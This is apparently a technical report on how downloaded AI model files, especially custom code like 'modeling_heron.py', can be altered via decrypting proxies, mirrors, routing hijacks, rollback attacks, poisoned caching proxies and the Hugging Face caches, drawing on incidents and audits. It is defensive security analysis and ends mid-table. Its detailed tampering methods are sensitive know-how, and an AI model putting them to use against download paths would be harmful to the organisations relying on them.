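Eight hexadecimal digits are too few to stop a determined attacker. They allow about 4.3 billion combinations, and one computer can try that many variations of a small file and keep one that matches. A short prefix is enough to catch accidents and careless tampering, but a full digest has 64 digits, which makes such a search infeasible. The check also covers only weights that the program downloads through this function, so `check_hash` does not verify the Python code that PyTorch Hub fetches from a GitHub repository.

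An independent Hugging Face client for the Elixir programming language lets the caller supply the whole digest. Its change log on Hex, the Elixir package registry, lists two options added in January 2026. `verify_checksum` computes the SHA-256 digest after a download, and `expected_sha256` compares that digest with a value from the caller and returns an error if they differ. Only the comparison can expose a changed file, and only if the engineer got the expected value from somewhere other than the bank's proxy.

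## Changing files on the network path

The Hugging Face client doesn't compare an ordinary download with a digest, so a file's main protection while it crosses the network is TLS.

### What TLS guarantees

TLS assures the client that the bytes it receives come unaltered from a server with a valid certificate for the domain name the client requested. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a domain name, such as huggingface.co. Organizations called certificate authorities issue certificates, and every client has a list of the authorities it trusts.

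*The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (Rescorla, 2026) defines the current standard. When the engineer at the bank connects to the hub, the client and the server first agree on secret keys. The server then sends its certificate and signs the messages exchanged so far, which proves that it holds the certificate's private key. The client checks the signature, checks that a trusted authority issued the certificate, and compares the name in the certificate with the one it asked for. From then on, both sides encrypt their data in a way that reveals any changed byte. This protection is meant to hold even if an attacker has complete control of the network. Such an attacker could block the engineer's download but couldn't add a line to `modeling_heron.py`.

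The TLS guarantee depends on four things. The client must ask for the right name and check the certificate. Certificate authorities must not issue a certificate for that name to anyone else. The server must be free of intruders, because TLS protects a file only after it leaves the server.

*Service Identity in TLS* (Saint-Andre and Salz, 2023) explains that the name that TLS checks typically comes from a person, a configuration setting or a web address. Anyone who can change the bank's `HF_ENDPOINT` setting can therefore send the client to their own server, which can have a valid certificate for its own name. For a large file, the client also takes the name of the download server from the hub's reply, so an attacker who could alter that reply would choose which name TLS checks.

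### Certificate checks that users turn off

Version 1.0 of the Hugging Face client moved to a web library called HTTPX, according to Hugging Face's *Hub Python Library documentation*. HTTPX checks certificates by default, but a program can turn the check off, as described on HTTPX's *SSL* page. Several users have described doing this, or trying to, in order to get rid of an error message.

A GitHub user called ashic worked on a company network with a proxy from the security firm Zscaler. The team had turned off certificate checking to download models outside production. Their downloads failed when version 2.28 of Requests, the web library that the client used at the time, stopped their method of turning off checks from working. When ashic asked for an official way to do it, a maintainer replied that the need seemed "quite niche" and that the team could stay on an older version of Requests.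 Hugging Face had good reason not to add the option, but the workaround left the team with an outdated library and no certificate checks.

With the check off, the connection is still encrypted, so the address still begins with "https" and the download works. But the client accepts any certificate, including one made by an attacker. Rescorla warns that such a connection has no protection against an active attacker-in-the-middle unless the client verifies the server's key some other way. The team wanted an exception for one company proxy, but the exception applied to every device between their machines and the hub.

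An exception to certificate checks can also cover much more than the download that failed. The client has a global setting for how it makes web requests. Hugging Face explains that, once configured, this setting applies to all requests to the hub, which would include requests for Python files. In the forum thread *How to update requests.Session with proxies and verify parameter to be used*, a user behind a decrypting proxy tried to turn off the checks for all Hugging Face libraries because the company's certificate hadn't worked. Keeping such exceptions out of production, as ashic's team did, helps only if the other machines hold nothing valuable, and a developer's laptop often holds passwords and access tokens for other systems.

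Making the client trust the company's certificate is much safer. One user in the thread *SSL Error* exported that certificate from a work laptop and configured the client to use it. A reply in another thread, *SSLError*, recommends a package that makes Python use the operating system's list of trusted authorities. With either method, the client accepts the company's proxy but still rejects proxies with untrusted certificates.

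### Company proxies that decrypt traffic

A company that wants to inspect encrypted traffic can install its own root certificate on its staff's machines, which makes those machines trust the company as a certificate authority. When an engineer connects to huggingface.co, the company's proxy intercepts the connection and presents a certificate for huggingface.co that it made itself. The client accepts the certificate because it has the right name and a trusted issuer. The proxy opens a second TLS connection to the real huggingface.co and passes data between the two connections.

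The file is unencrypted between those two connections. The proxy can scan it for malware, and whoever controls the proxy can change it without causing a certificate error. A decrypting proxy allows these changes even while the engineer's settings still point to huggingface.co, unlike a caching proxy, which the client contacts by name.

Users may not realize that the proxy is there. In a 2022 GitHub issue, a user called prashansa was trying to fix a download error and thought that one of the hub's certificates was missing. A Hugging Face employee explained that the certificate belonged to a company proxy and that Amazon issued the hub's own certificate. Anyone can check for a proxy like this by looking at who issued the certificate their machine receives for huggingface.co. If the issuer is their employer or a security product, something on the way is decrypting the download.

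The proxy also takes over checking the hub's certificate. The engineer's machine never sees that certificate, so if the proxy checks it badly, an attacker between the proxy and the hub could change the file without the engineer getting any warning. Theft of the root certificate's private key is a further risk, because the thief could make certificates for any website and the bank's machines would accept them, even on hotel Wi-Fi. These risks illustrate why Rescorla advises great care in adding trusted authorities.

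A company can exempt the hub's domains from decryption, which restores a single TLS connection from the hub to the engineer. It then has to scan model files after they arrive, for example on the machine that downloads them.

### Plain HTTP and false DNS answers

Plain HTTP has no encryption or certificates, so any device on the path can change a file. The real Hugging Face hub uses HTTPS, but downloads are at risk when a company points `HF_ENDPOINT` to an internal server whose address begins with `http://`, perhaps because nobody wanted to manage certificates for it. Dragonfly, the peer-to-peer system, has also had flaws involving plain HTTP and unchecked certificates.

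Attackers have tampered with software updates sent over plain HTTP for years. The cases in this section all involve ordinary software, not AI models. *PlushDaemon compromises network devices for adversary-in-the-middle attacks*, published by the security company ESET in November 2025, describes a China-aligned espionage group that takes over routers or similar devices on networks its targets use. ESET thinks the group gets into these devices through software flaws or weak administrator passwords.

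The group then interferes with DNS, the system that turns domain names into network addresses. Its program on the router forwards every DNS query to a server the group controls. If the name belongs to a software-update service, that server returns the address of another of the group's machines. ESET studied this most closely with Sogou Pinyin, a program for typing Chinese. The updater contacted the false server over HTTP, received an instruction to download a file, and requested the file from a genuine Sogou address. The router redirected that request too, and the updater received malware that then installed a backdoor.

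ESET lists victims from 2019 to 2025, including a university in Beijing, a Taiwanese electronics manufacturer and the Cambodian branch of a Japanese company. The updater used plain HTTP, so it couldn't authenticate the server, and it evidently didn't authenticate the file either. ESET found that the group had hijacked updates for many other popular Chinese programs in similar ways.

### Routing hijacks that obtain a valid certificate

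If the download uses TLS, an attacker who redirects the traffic also needs a certificate for the right domain name. Sometimes the redirection helps them get one. Before a certificate authority issues a certificate, it checks that the applicant controls the domain, for example by fetching agreed content from the website. This check often uses plain HTTP because the site may not have a certificate yet. If attackers can redirect the authority's request to their own server, they can supply the expected content and receive a valid certificate.

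They can do this by abusing BGP, the protocol networks use to announce which internet addresses they can reach. A network can falsely announce that it can reach someone else's addresses, and neighbouring networks that accept the announcement will send it traffic meant for those addresses.

On 3 February 2022, attackers used this method to steal about $2 million in cryptocurrency from users of KLAYswap, a South Korean exchange. As Birge-Lee, Wang and colleagues explain in *Attackers exploit fundamental flaw in the web's security to steal $2 million*, KLAYswap's web page loaded JavaScript from a server belonging to Kakao, a Korean technology company. The attackers announced routes to Kakao's addresses and obtained a certificate for the Kakao server's name from the certificate authority ZeroSSL. They then served a changed version of the JavaScript over TLS. Visitors' browsers accepted the certificate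 and ran the code, which redirected their transactions to the attackers. KLAYswap said the attack lasted two hours, according to the Internet Society's *KlaySwap*.

Kakao and KLAYswap were both using TLS properly, but nothing checked the file itself. A web page can list the digest of a script it loads from elsewhere, and browsers then refuse to run anything different. Since the changed script ran, KLAYswap's page evidently had no such digest. This case is the closest here to Heron, because the page fetched code by name from another organization's server and ran it immediately.

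Phill Hallam-Baker, who worked on the web's original certificate system, objected in a comment that KLAYswap was at fault, because nobody should move that much money with a system whose security depends on JavaScript in a browser. Birge-Lee agreed that better web development could have prevented this theft, but replied that the attackers could have hijacked KLAYswap's own domain instead. That reply seems right, and it applies to models too. If the bank copied Heron to its own server, it would no longer depend on the route to the hub each time it loaded the model, but its machines would still depend on the route to that server.

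#### Checking a domain from several places

False routes often spread to only part of the internet. If a certificate authority repeats its check from several distant places, some requests will probably reach the real server, and the results will differ. Let's Encrypt, the largest web certificate authority, adopted this method in February 2020. According to Birge-Lee and colleagues, it was still the only authority doing so when they wrote about the KLAYswap theft, so attackers could often apply to another one.

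The rule now applies to every publicly trusted certificate authority. The CA/Browser Forum, where certificate authorities and browser makers agree on common rules, approved it in July 2024 with no votes against (CA/Browser Forum, *Ballot SC067v3*, 2024). *Clarification on multiple RIR requirement for MPIC* (Bonjean, 2026) quotes the requirement for at least three remote locations from 15 March 2026, with the agreeing locations spread over at least two of the world's internet registry regions. The certificate authority SwissSign says the minimum rises to four locations in June and five in December, at least 500 kilometres apart. DigiCert, another authority, planned to use six from 1 December, two weeks before the deadline.

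This makes the KLAYswap method much harder to repeat, but not impossible, because some false routes spread widely enough to affect the checks from every location. RPKI, a system that lets networks check who may announce an address, can limit that spread, but it covered only about 35% of the global routing table when Birge-Lee and colleagues wrote. According to the CA/Browser Forum's ballot, localized hijacks remain a significant threat even with RPKI, so authorities also need the checks from several places.

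The maximum lifetime of certificates also fell to 200 days in March 2026 and will fall to 47 days by March 2029, according to the consultancy Encryption Consulting. A shorter lifetime limits how long someone can use a fraudulent certificate, but it would not have stopped attackers who needed only two hours.

### A compromised server

Stricter certificate rules don't help if the attacker is inside the organization that runs the genuine server. Saint-Andre and Salz point out that the certificate check doesn't detect bad behaviour by the server it identifies.

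Notepad++, a free text editor for Windows, had this problem in 2025. CERT-Renater's *Notepad++ Hijacked by State-Sponsored Hackers* (2026) reproduces an account that its maintainer, Don Ho, published on 2 February 2026. Starting in June, attackers compromised the company that hosted the Notepad++ website. They lost access to the server on 2 September, when the company updated its software, but until 2 December they kept passwords for internal services that could still let them redirect some update requests. A security expert who investigated thought the attack itself had stopped on 10 November.

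The attackers redirected only selected users, whose updaters received instructions to download a malicious installer. The updater normally used an HTTPS address, but someone with control inside a hosting company can change a reply before TLS protects it. Ho wrote that investigators were still working out exactly how the redirection worked.

The Notepad++ updater also lacked a check on the file it downloaded. Notepad++ (2025) announced on 9 December that version 8.8.9 would verify the installer's signature and certificate and stop the update if either was wrong. *Notepad++ secures update channel in wake of supply chain compromise* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that version 8.9.2 added a check on the signed file that contains the download address. It also says that the malicious updates installed a backdoor called Chrysalis, the attack tool Cobalt Strike, or both, and that organizations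 in Asia, South America, the United States and Europe received them.

The hosting company found no sign that the attackers had targeted its other customers on that server. It suggested that they had chosen Notepad++ because they knew its updater verified downloads poorly. The Hugging Face client's ordinary download route has a similar weakness.

### How far HTTPS stops interception

HTTPS largely stops attackers who control only the network near the user. If PlushDaemon took over the bank's router and redirected requests for huggingface.co, its server would have no valid certificate for that name, and the client would refuse the connection. Sogou's updater was vulnerable because it still used plain HTTP. HTTPS protects much less against attackers elsewhere. The table assumes that the engineer's client uses HTTPS and has its normal settings.

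| What the attacker controls | Can they change `modeling_heron.py`? | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Shared Wi-Fi, a router or DNS answers | No, though they can block the download | Turning off certificate checks or using plain HTTP would let them |
| A decrypting company proxy | Yes | Exempting the hub from decryption would stop them |
| Internet routes | Only if they also obtain a certificate for the hub's name | Domain checks from several places make this harder |
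| The hub, mirror or caching proxy that the client contacts | Yes | Checking the file against a digest or signature from a separate, trusted source would expose the change |

TLS stops the most common attackers, since almost anyone can set up a Wi-Fi hotspot but very few people can announce false internet routes. HTTPS has therefore prevented much opportunistic tampering. But a company's proxy or mirror may supply models to hundreds of machines, so an attacker who compromises one can reach far more users than someone in a café. For a bank that keeps certificate checks on, those servers deserve more attention than public Wi-Fi.

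## Mirrors, caching proxies and peer-to-peer distribution

The bank's engineer can't use TLS to check whether a mirror's copy of Heron matches the lab's. The same limit applies to every server that keeps copies of other people's files.

### Kinds of intermediary

Someone whose network blocks huggingface.co or reaches it slowly can set `HF_ENDPOINT` to a public mirror's address and keep using the same client and model names. The engineer's script would still request Heron under the lab's name, so the only sign of where the files came from might be a setting that a colleague added months ago.

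Some hubs also synchronize from other hubs. OpenCSG, for example, has thousands of bulk-imported repositories. Its users haven't redirected their downloads, and they may not realize that a model's publisher never uploaded it there. To compare the copy with the original, they would first have to find the original.

Companies usually run their caching proxies on a product such as JFrog's Artifactory or Sonatype's Nexus. According to GitHub's *Attacks on Maven proxy repositories*, they use these servers to share private packages, control which outside software their staff use, and reduce outside traffic. Because the proxy keeps what it fetches, one bad download can reach everyone in the company who later requests that file.

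A model registry is a server from which programs download models by name. Ollama, a popular program for running models locally, uses its official registry by default. It can also download models from private registries, which anyone can set up, as the security company Wiz points out in *Probllama*.

Peer-to-peer systems for distributing models exist because models are so large. CNCF, the foundation that hosts Dragonfly, gives the example of a 130-gigabyte model that 200 machines need. If each machine downloads its own copy, the hub has to send 26 terabytes, and it may limit the rate. With Dragonfly, a machine called the seed peer downloads the model once, and the machines then pass pieces to one another. Most of the machines never contact the hub. A company such as a bank can also load the seed peer in advance and distribute the model on a network with no internet connection.

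### Why a copy may differ from the original

A dishonest operator can change files for everyone or only for selected users. An intruder who has taken over an honest operator's server can do the same until someone notices. The bank could work with an honest operator to find out which files changed and when, but it would have to stop using a dishonest operator's mirror and replace everything that came from it.

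An attacker can sometimes poison one entry in a caching proxy without taking over the server, by exploiting a flaw in how the proxy stores files. The attack is hard to notice because the other files stay intact and the administrators see no strange login.

A copy can also be stale, because mirrors take time to pick up changes. A stale copy is genuine and usually harmless, but it is dangerous if the publisher has fixed a security flaw since the mirror last updated. An attacker can also create this situation deliberately.

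### Rollback and freeze

A rollback attack gives the user an old version of a file instead of the current one. A freeze attack hides newer versions so that the user keeps the one they have. *A Look In the Mirror* (Cappos, Samuel and colleagues, 2008) describes both in a study of how Linux systems install software, calling rollback a "replay attack". These attacks suit someone who can't forge a file but knows a weakness in an old one.

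Suppose the lab publishes Heron in March, then finds and fixes a security flaw in `modeling_heron.py` in June. In a rollback, a new employee at the bank asks a mirror for "main" in July and receives the March commit. In a freeze, the engineer already has the March commit and never gets the fix because the mirror keeps presenting that commit as the newest. An attacker can also cause a freeze without a mirror by blocking the client's metadata requests.

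The lab produced every byte in these examples, so a digest or signature it made in March would still match. Checking the contents can't expose the attack unless the check also covers the date. *Attacks on Package Managers*, by Cappos, Samuel and colleagues, gives the example of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. A mirror could keep a client on an insecure version of OpenSSL by serving an old list of files that is still correctly signed.

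In 2008 most package managers refused to replace an installed package with an older one, so rollback worked mainly on new installations. The Hugging Face client has less information for detecting a rollback. If a mirror answers a request for "main" with an old commit, the commit hash doesn't show that it is old.

To the user, a freeze looks just like a slow mirror. Cappos and colleagues advised people to use several sources to check that the versions on offer were recent. For Heron, the engineer could look at the hub's own page over a different connection. This would show that the mirror's copy was old, but not why.

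### The 2008 study of Linux mirrors

A package manager is the program that installs and updates software on a system such as Linux, usually with full administrator rights. Nearly all popular Linux distributions (versions of Linux, such as Debian and Fedora) relied on mirrors run by outside organizations. To find out what one of those mirrors could do to its users, Cappos and colleagues examined ten package managers: the eight most popular on Linux, one for the related BSD systems, and Stork, which researchers used.

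The assumed attacker had fairly modest abilities. They could send a client any file but had no key for signing packages and knew of no flaws in the newest versions. They did have old versions, which are easy to find on outdated mirrors, and knew how to exploit some of them.

The researchers first tested whether an attacker could run an official mirror. They invented a company called Lockdown Hosting, with a website and a fictitious administrator, and rented a server for $200 a month. They offered it as a mirror to CentOS, Debian, Fedora, openSUSE and Ubuntu. All five accepted it, and computers began downloading from it, including some belonging to military and government organizations. The researchers didn't attack anyone, and kept their mirrors correct and up to date.

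To estimate the possible harm, they recorded client requests to their CentOS mirror for 13 days and calculated how many of those clients an attacker could have compromised under each package manager's rules. For the figures below, they assumed that the attacker could exploit 25 old package versions.

| What the publisher signs | Package managers | What a malicious mirror could install | Estimated clients compromised |
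|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Pacman, ports, Slaktool | Anything the attacker wrote | Roughly 3,500 |
| Each package, but not its description | YUM, urpmi | Old packages, including ones nobody asked for | Roughly 3,500 |
| Each package's description, separately | Portage | Any mixture of old versions | About 900 |
| One list that covers every package | APT, APT-RPM, YaST, Stork | Old versions that were all current at the same time | Under 500 |
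| The same list, with protection against rollback and freeze | A modified Stork | Only current packages | None |

YUM and urpmi were vulnerable even though their packages were signed. A package's description lists the other packages it needs, and nothing protected that list. A mirror could add an old, flawed package to the list, and the package manager would install it along with the requested package because both had genuine signatures.

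The order of the rows is more reliable than the numbers. The researchers had no good data on which old versions an attacker could exploit, so they chose versions at random. They thought a real attacker would do better by concentrating on popular packages. On the other hand, the figures for Portage, APT, APT-RPM, YaST and the original Stork are upper bounds, because the researchers couldn't tell from the request log which downloads were new installations. The estimates also leave out any safeguards that a distribution added.

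OpenSUSE sent package descriptions from its own server and used mirrors only for the packages, which made an attack by a mirror much harder. Hugging Face could get similar protection from using separate servers for large files, but only if its client compared the digests.

Fedora had made attacks easier by letting a mirror's administrator claim a range of internet addresses and receive the requests from that range, so an attacker could target one country or organization. Many distributions automatically checked for outdated mirrors. Cappos and colleagues expected that a mirror could recognize the checking machine and send it current files while sending other users different files, though they didn't try it. The same method would work against a bank that tested a model mirror from one well-known monitoring machine.

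The researchers' main remedy was a signed list with an expiry date, so that clients would refuse an expired list. When they added such a list to Stork, the total overhead of its signatures was between 2% and 5%. The Update Framework later built on similar ideas. Samuel and Cappos (2009), in *package managers still vulnerable*, reported that most major package managers and distributions had begun to address the flaws, but some of the most popular still didn't fully protect their users.

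In an ordinary download, the Hugging Face client checks neither a signature nor a digest, so someone who uses it with a mirror is in the same position as a Pacman user in 2008. An attacker who controls the mirror can send new code and doesn't need to find an old version with a flaw. Model users are better off in one way, because CentOS and Fedora sent people to mirrors automatically, whereas a Hugging Face user or their employer has to choose one. An attacker would therefore need to attract users to a new mirror or break into one that people already use.

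### The Dragonfly audit

Dragonfly began as a system for distributing container images (software packaged with everything it needs to run) at Alibaba's scale. In July 2023, two consultants from the security firm Trail of Bits spent two weeks reviewing it, in part to determine whether an attacker-in-the-middle could change the files that machines passed to one another. *DragonFly2 Security Assessment* (Płatek and Alws, 2023) reports 19 findings, five of them of high severity.

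Dragonfly's central server, the Manager, can "preheat" the network by having it fetch files before anyone asks for them. Two parts of the Manager that contacted outside servers accepted any TLS certificate, and administrators had no setting to correct this. One of them fetched manifests, which list the pieces of a container image. An attacker on the network path could pose as the outside server and have the Manager preheat the wrong data. The flaw is tracked as CVE-2025-59347.

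Dragonfly's scheduler, which decides which machines exchange pieces, downloaded some files from other machines over plain HTTP (CVE-2025-59410). It did this only for files that Dragonfly classed as "tiny", so a 20-kilobyte file like `modeling_heron.py` may have been too large to be downloaded this way.

**MD5 digests.** Dragonfly cut each file into pieces and computed a digest of each piece with MD5, an old hash function. It then computed a SHA-256 digest of the list of MD5 digests. For a file with pieces p₁ to pₙ, the result was:

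SHA-256(MD5(p₁), MD5(p₂), …, MD5(pₙ))

MD5 is weak because people can construct collisions, which are pairs of different inputs with the same digest. SHA-256 is strong, but here it protects only the list of MD5 digests. If someone replaces p₁ with a different piece that has the same MD5 digest, the list and its SHA-256 digest stay the same.

Płatek and Alws illustrate this with Alice, whose machine is part of the network. She creates an innocent image and a malicious one with the same MD5 digest. Other people test the innocent image and vouch for it. When Bob requests it, Alice's machine sends him the malicious one, which matches the digest he knows.

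Alice had to prepare both images in advance. OSV's *DragonFly has weak integrity checks for downloaded files* (2025) notes that MD5 still resists preimage attacks, in which the attacker has to find an input that matches an existing digest. The weakness would therefore help a dishonest publisher show reviewers one file and send users another, but it wouldn't by itself let an outsider replace an honest lab's code. A SHA-256 digest of the whole file would have exposed Alice's swap.

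#### How the flaws combine

Płatek and Alws describe an attacker who can't join the peer-to-peer network but can change traffic between its machines. The attacker alters a tiny file in transit over HTTP, and the weak integrity checks don't detect the change. GitLab's *CVE-2025-59410* (2025) describes the same attack.

MD5 collisions don't fully explain this, because the attacker would be altering someone else's file. Code the auditors quote for an unrelated finding suggests a simpler explanation. After downloading a tiny file, the scheduler compares its length with the expected length. If it made no other check, the attacker only had to keep the length the same, as with the Hugging Face client's size check.

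The certificate flaw could let in false data earlier, during preheating. Any digest that Dragonfly computed from that data would match it, so uncompromised machines would pass it on without an error. Płatek and Alws don't describe these steps, but they warn that preheating the wrong data would later cause problems with file integrity.

TLS between the machines might not have helped much either. The Manager issued a certificate for any IP address a machine requested, without checking that the machine held that address. Someone controlling one machine could therefore get a valid certificate for another's address, which made authentication between machines almost useless.

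#### Which version fixed them

The public advisories appeared in September 2025, two years after the audit, and list version 2.1.0 as the fix for all three flaws. SentinelOne's *CVE-2025-59347* lists it for the certificate flaw, GitLab for the HTTP flaw, and OSV for the MD5 digests.

The audit casts doubt on the advisories' listing of Dragonfly 2.1.0 as safe. CNCF (2023) announced that version on 7 August 2023. When Płatek and Alws reviewed the fixes on 18 August, they marked the certificate and HTTP flaws as resolved but the MD5 flaw as unresolved, because they had seen no change that addressed it. The flaw that let machines get certificates for other machines' addresses was also still open. The change log *github dragonflyoss/dragonfly v2.1.1* includes at least one other audit fix, so some of the repairs evidently came after 2.1.0. A company that still runs 2.1.0 should upgrade.

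Upgrading may also not be enough, because the HTTP fix made the protocol configurable. Administrators should check that their installation uses TLS for these downloads.

Dragonfly (2025) announced that version 2.2.0 changed the check on piece content to CRC-32C, a fast checksum. CRC-32C detects accidental damage well but offers no protection against an attacker, who can change a piece and then adjust four other bytes to restore the original checksum. This is much harder with MD5, so CRC-32C is faster but worse at detecting tampering unless something else checks the finished file.

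In July 2025, Dragonfly (2025) thanked a CNCF security group for a second audit and listed version 2.3.0 as including fixes. The package documentation in pkg.go.dev's *digest* (2026) shows that version 2.4.1 still defined MD5 as an option, alongside SHA-256 and other stronger hash functions, but doesn't show which one Dragonfly used for any particular file.

#### When Dragonfly began to carry models

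Dragonfly has distributed files from Hugging Face since at least November 2023, a few months after the audit. Gaius (2023), a Dragonfly maintainer, published a guide to sending Hugging Face downloads through it. In the guide's setup, only large files went through the network of peers. When downloading the Falcon model, for example, the 57-kilobyte `modeling_falcon.py` came from the hub as usual, and the 2.6-gigabyte weights came through Dragonfly.

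The guide's sample configuration also set Dragonfly to ignore HTTPS certificate errors. Its single-file example downloaded `pytorch_model.bin`, a name normally used for pickle weights. The guide was for trying out the system, but anyone who copied its settings into production would have reintroduced much the same weakness as the Manager's certificate flaw.

Direct support for model hubs came much later. Dragonfly's *P2P accelerated AI model downloads* (2026) announced in March that the download tool could accept Hugging Face and ModelScope addresses. According to CNCF's April description of the feature, downloading a whole repository sends every file through the peers, which would include `modeling_heron.py`.

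Dragonfly 2.5.0 appears to have changed this. According to CNCF's *Dragonfly v2.5.0 is released!* (June 2026), large-file data goes through the peers and other repository data comes through Git. The weights would then still go through the peers, but the Python files would normally bypass them. A company therefore has to check which version it runs and how its staff download models to know how exposed its custom code is.

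The same release added two features that could help after an incident. Administrators can block particular downloads across the network, and a new command-line tool can list and remove the files stored on a machine. CNCF presents blocking as a way to handle sudden surges of requests, but it would also stop downloads of a file the bank knew was bad.

### Poisoned entries in caching proxies

In November 2024, Michael Stepankin of GitHub Security Lab presented a study of Artifactory, Nexus and a smaller open-source alternative called Reposilite. Companies use these products as proxies for Maven, a system for distributing Java software.

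The most relevant flaw is CVE-2024-6915 in Artifactory, which let an attacker make the proxy store one package under another package's name. Artifactory and the upstream server interpreted some web addresses differently. As GitHub explains, an attacker could send a request that Artifactory matched to one package and the upstream server matched to another. Artifactory then saved the upstream server's reply under the first package's name, so anyone who later requested that package received the second.

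Stepankin demonstrated this with two packages from npm, the main source of JavaScript software. A request for `is-even` returned `is-odd`. The npm client warned that the names didn't match, then installed the package anyway. A checksum might not have stopped this, because an attacker who can change entries on the proxy may be able to change the checksum there too.

The attack affected only Artifactory servers with at least one proxy repository (GitHub Security Lab, 2024). It also required an upstream server that interpreted addresses in a particular way, which npm and the Docker registry did but Maven Central and the Python Package Index didn't. Artifactory can also cache Hugging Face models, but Stepankin's published comparison of upstream servers doesn't include Hugging Face, so whether the attack would have worked on Heron is unknown.

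JFrog fixed the flaw on 5 August 2024, a week after the report, with version 7.90.6. OSV's *BIT-artifactory-2024-6915* (2024) also lists fixed releases for seven older version lines and gives the severity as 9.3 out of 10. Such a fix prevents new poisoning but may leave poisoned files already in the cache. After upgrading, a careful administrator would delete the cached files and fetch them again, or compare them with the originals.

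Attackers can also use a malicious package to compromise the proxy that stores it, by exploiting flaws in how the proxy unpacks archives, reads package descriptions or displays the contents to administrators. Stepankin found that a specially made archive could overwrite files on a Reposilite server. He also found a way to run code on Nexus 2, in some cases without logging in. An attacker who publishes one package upstream could gain control of a company's proxy and everything it serves.

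### Ollama's registry flaw

The danger with Ollama was that a registry could attack the machine downloading from it. When Ollama fetches a model, the registry first sends a manifest listing the model's files and their digests. Ollama names each file on disk after its digest, much as the Hugging Face client uses the ETag.

Wiz found that Ollama used this value without checking that it was a digest. A malicious registry could send a file path instead and make Ollama write outside its model folder, which let Wiz's researchers run their own code on the machine. They didn't need custom model code, pickle weights or a trust setting, because the damage happened during the download.

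The risk depended heavily on how Ollama was installed. A standard Linux installation accepted requests only from the same machine by default, but the Docker version ran with full administrator rights and accepted requests from the network. Ollama had no built-in login, so an attacker who could reach such a server could make it fetch a model from the attacker's registry. Wiz found more than 1,000 Ollama servers exposed to the internet, though not all necessarily had the flaw.

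Wiz reported the problem on 5 May 2024. Ollama's developers wrote a fix in about four hours and released it in version 0.1.34 three days later. OSV's *CVE-2024-37032* (2024) explains that Ollama hadn't checked that digests had the 64 hexadecimal digits of SHA-256. Checking the format stops a registry from writing to other parts of the disk, but a dishonest registry can still send a changed model with a matching digest.

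## Poisoned caches and later loads

Cache poisoning means placing a changed file in a cache so that later requests or loads receive it. Suppose the bank discovers that its caching proxy has been sending out a changed `modeling_heron.py`, and repairs the proxy. The repair doesn't remove the copies already on its engineers' machines. On a machine that runs custom code, the changed file can stay in both the hub cache and the module cache.

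### The hub cache

The hub cache is normally in the user's home folder, at `~/.cache/huggingface/hub`, with one folder for each repository. If the lab's account is called `lab`, Heron's folder is `models--lab--heron`. That folder keeps the stored files in `blobs`, the links to them in `snapshots` and the last known commits in `refs`.

Commits that contain the same file share one blob. In an example from Hugging Face's *Hub Local Cache*, two commits contain the same 321-megabyte weights file, which is stored only once. One bad download can reach several programs, because every Python library built on the Hugging Face client uses the same cache, including Transformers, Diffusers and vLLM (a program for serving models to many users). The C++ language-model program llama.cpp uses the same cache layout.

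A fourth folder, `.no_exist`, has an empty marker for each file that the client requested and the hub didn't have, which saves a request next time. A false "not found" can persist there too. If a mirror hid Heron's safetensors weights, the marker could cause Transformers to keep loading the older pickle format even after the mirror was working properly again.

On Windows machines that don't support links, the client puts a full copy of each file in `snapshots` and doesn't use `blobs`. Anyone looking for a bad file there has to search every commit's folder.

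### The module cache

The module cache, from which Transformers imports custom code, is normally at `~/.cache/huggingface/modules`, with a folder for each commit of each model.

Hugging Face's code from July 2026 shows how `modeling_heron.py` gets from one cache to the other. Transformers first requests the file from the client, which returns its location in the hub cache. It reads that copy to find out which packages and other Python files the code needs. Then it copies the file to the module cache, unless a file with the same name is already there under the same commit. In that case, it keeps the existing file without comparing the two. Finally, it imports the file in the module cache.

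The file that Transformers reads for its list of requirements can therefore differ from the file it runs. A security team that examined only the hub cache could find a clean `modeling_heron.py` on a machine that was running a harmful one.

Transformers checks code from a local folder more thoroughly than code from the hub. For a local model, it names the folder in the module cache after the first 16 digits of a SHA-256 digest of the Python files, so changed code normally gets a new folder. It also compares any existing copy with the source and replaces the copy if they differ. For a hub model, it names the folder after the commit hash that the server sent, and never checks that hash against the file.

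### When the client reuses a file

The client also relies mostly on whether a file exists to decide whether to reuse it. The table shows what the July 2026 code does when nobody has forced a download.

| Request | What is in the hub cache | What the client does |
|---|---|---|
| A full commit hash | The file, under that commit | Uses it without contacting the hub |
| A branch or tag, and the hub replies | The file, under the commit the hub gives | Uses it without looking at its ETag |
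| Any revision, and the hub replies | Nothing under that commit, but a blob with the right ETag | Links the blob to the commit |
| A branch or tag, and the hub is unreachable | The file, under the last known commit | Uses it |

In the second case, the client has just received the file's current ETag from the hub. It could compare the ETag with the name of the blob it is about to use, which would take almost no time. Because a commit hash always refers to the same files, this check would be useful only if an earlier reply had been false.

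### How one bad download keeps running

Suppose the attacker controls the bank's proxy for one day. The proxy passes on the genuine commit hash for Heron but sends the changed file (ETag B) instead of the genuine one (ETag A).

1. **Monday.** The engineer loads Heron with the trust setting on. The client stores the changed file as blob B and links it to the genuine commit. Transformers copies it to the module cache and runs it.
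2. **Tuesday.** The engineer works without a connection, in offline mode. As Hugging Face explains, the client then makes no requests to the hub and uses only cached files. The harmful code runs again.
3. **Wednesday.** The bank repairs its proxy, which now sends the genuine commit hash and the ETag A. The client already has a file under that commit, so it doesn't download the clean one. The harmful code runs.
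4. **Thursday.** The engineer hears about the incident and forces a new download. The clean file arrives as blob A, but the client creates a link only where none exists, and the old link still leads to blob B. Transformers finds its own old copy in the module cache and runs that.

The upstream repository was clean all week. Transformers could warn the engineer about new code only on Monday, because after that the file no longer counted as new.

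A new commit from the lab would usually end this. The client would look for blob A, fail to find it and download the clean file, and Transformers would create a new folder in the module cache. But the attacker could have labelled the changed file with the genuine ETag, A. If the lab's next commit only corrected the README, `modeling_heron.py` would still have the ETag A, and the client would link the bad blob to the new commit. The harmful file would then be in the cached copy of a version the lab published after the attack ended. It would stay there until the lab edited `modeling_heron.py` or someone cleared the cache.

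Downloading Heron to a separate folder may not produce a fresh copy either. Unless the engineer forces the download, the client first looks in the hub cache for the same commit and copies the file from there. It then records the ETag it has just received from the hub beside the copy, so the engineer would have the harmful file with the genuine file's ETag. Reading the code in that folder would still expose the change, since it is the code that would run from there.

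### Removing a poisoned file

The client doesn't clear any of this up by itself. Hugging Face's *Manage huggingface_hub cache-system*, an older guide, explains that the client keeps earlier files when it downloads a new revision, in case the user needs them again. Someone has to delete them from both caches.

| Action | Effect on the harmful file |
|---|---|
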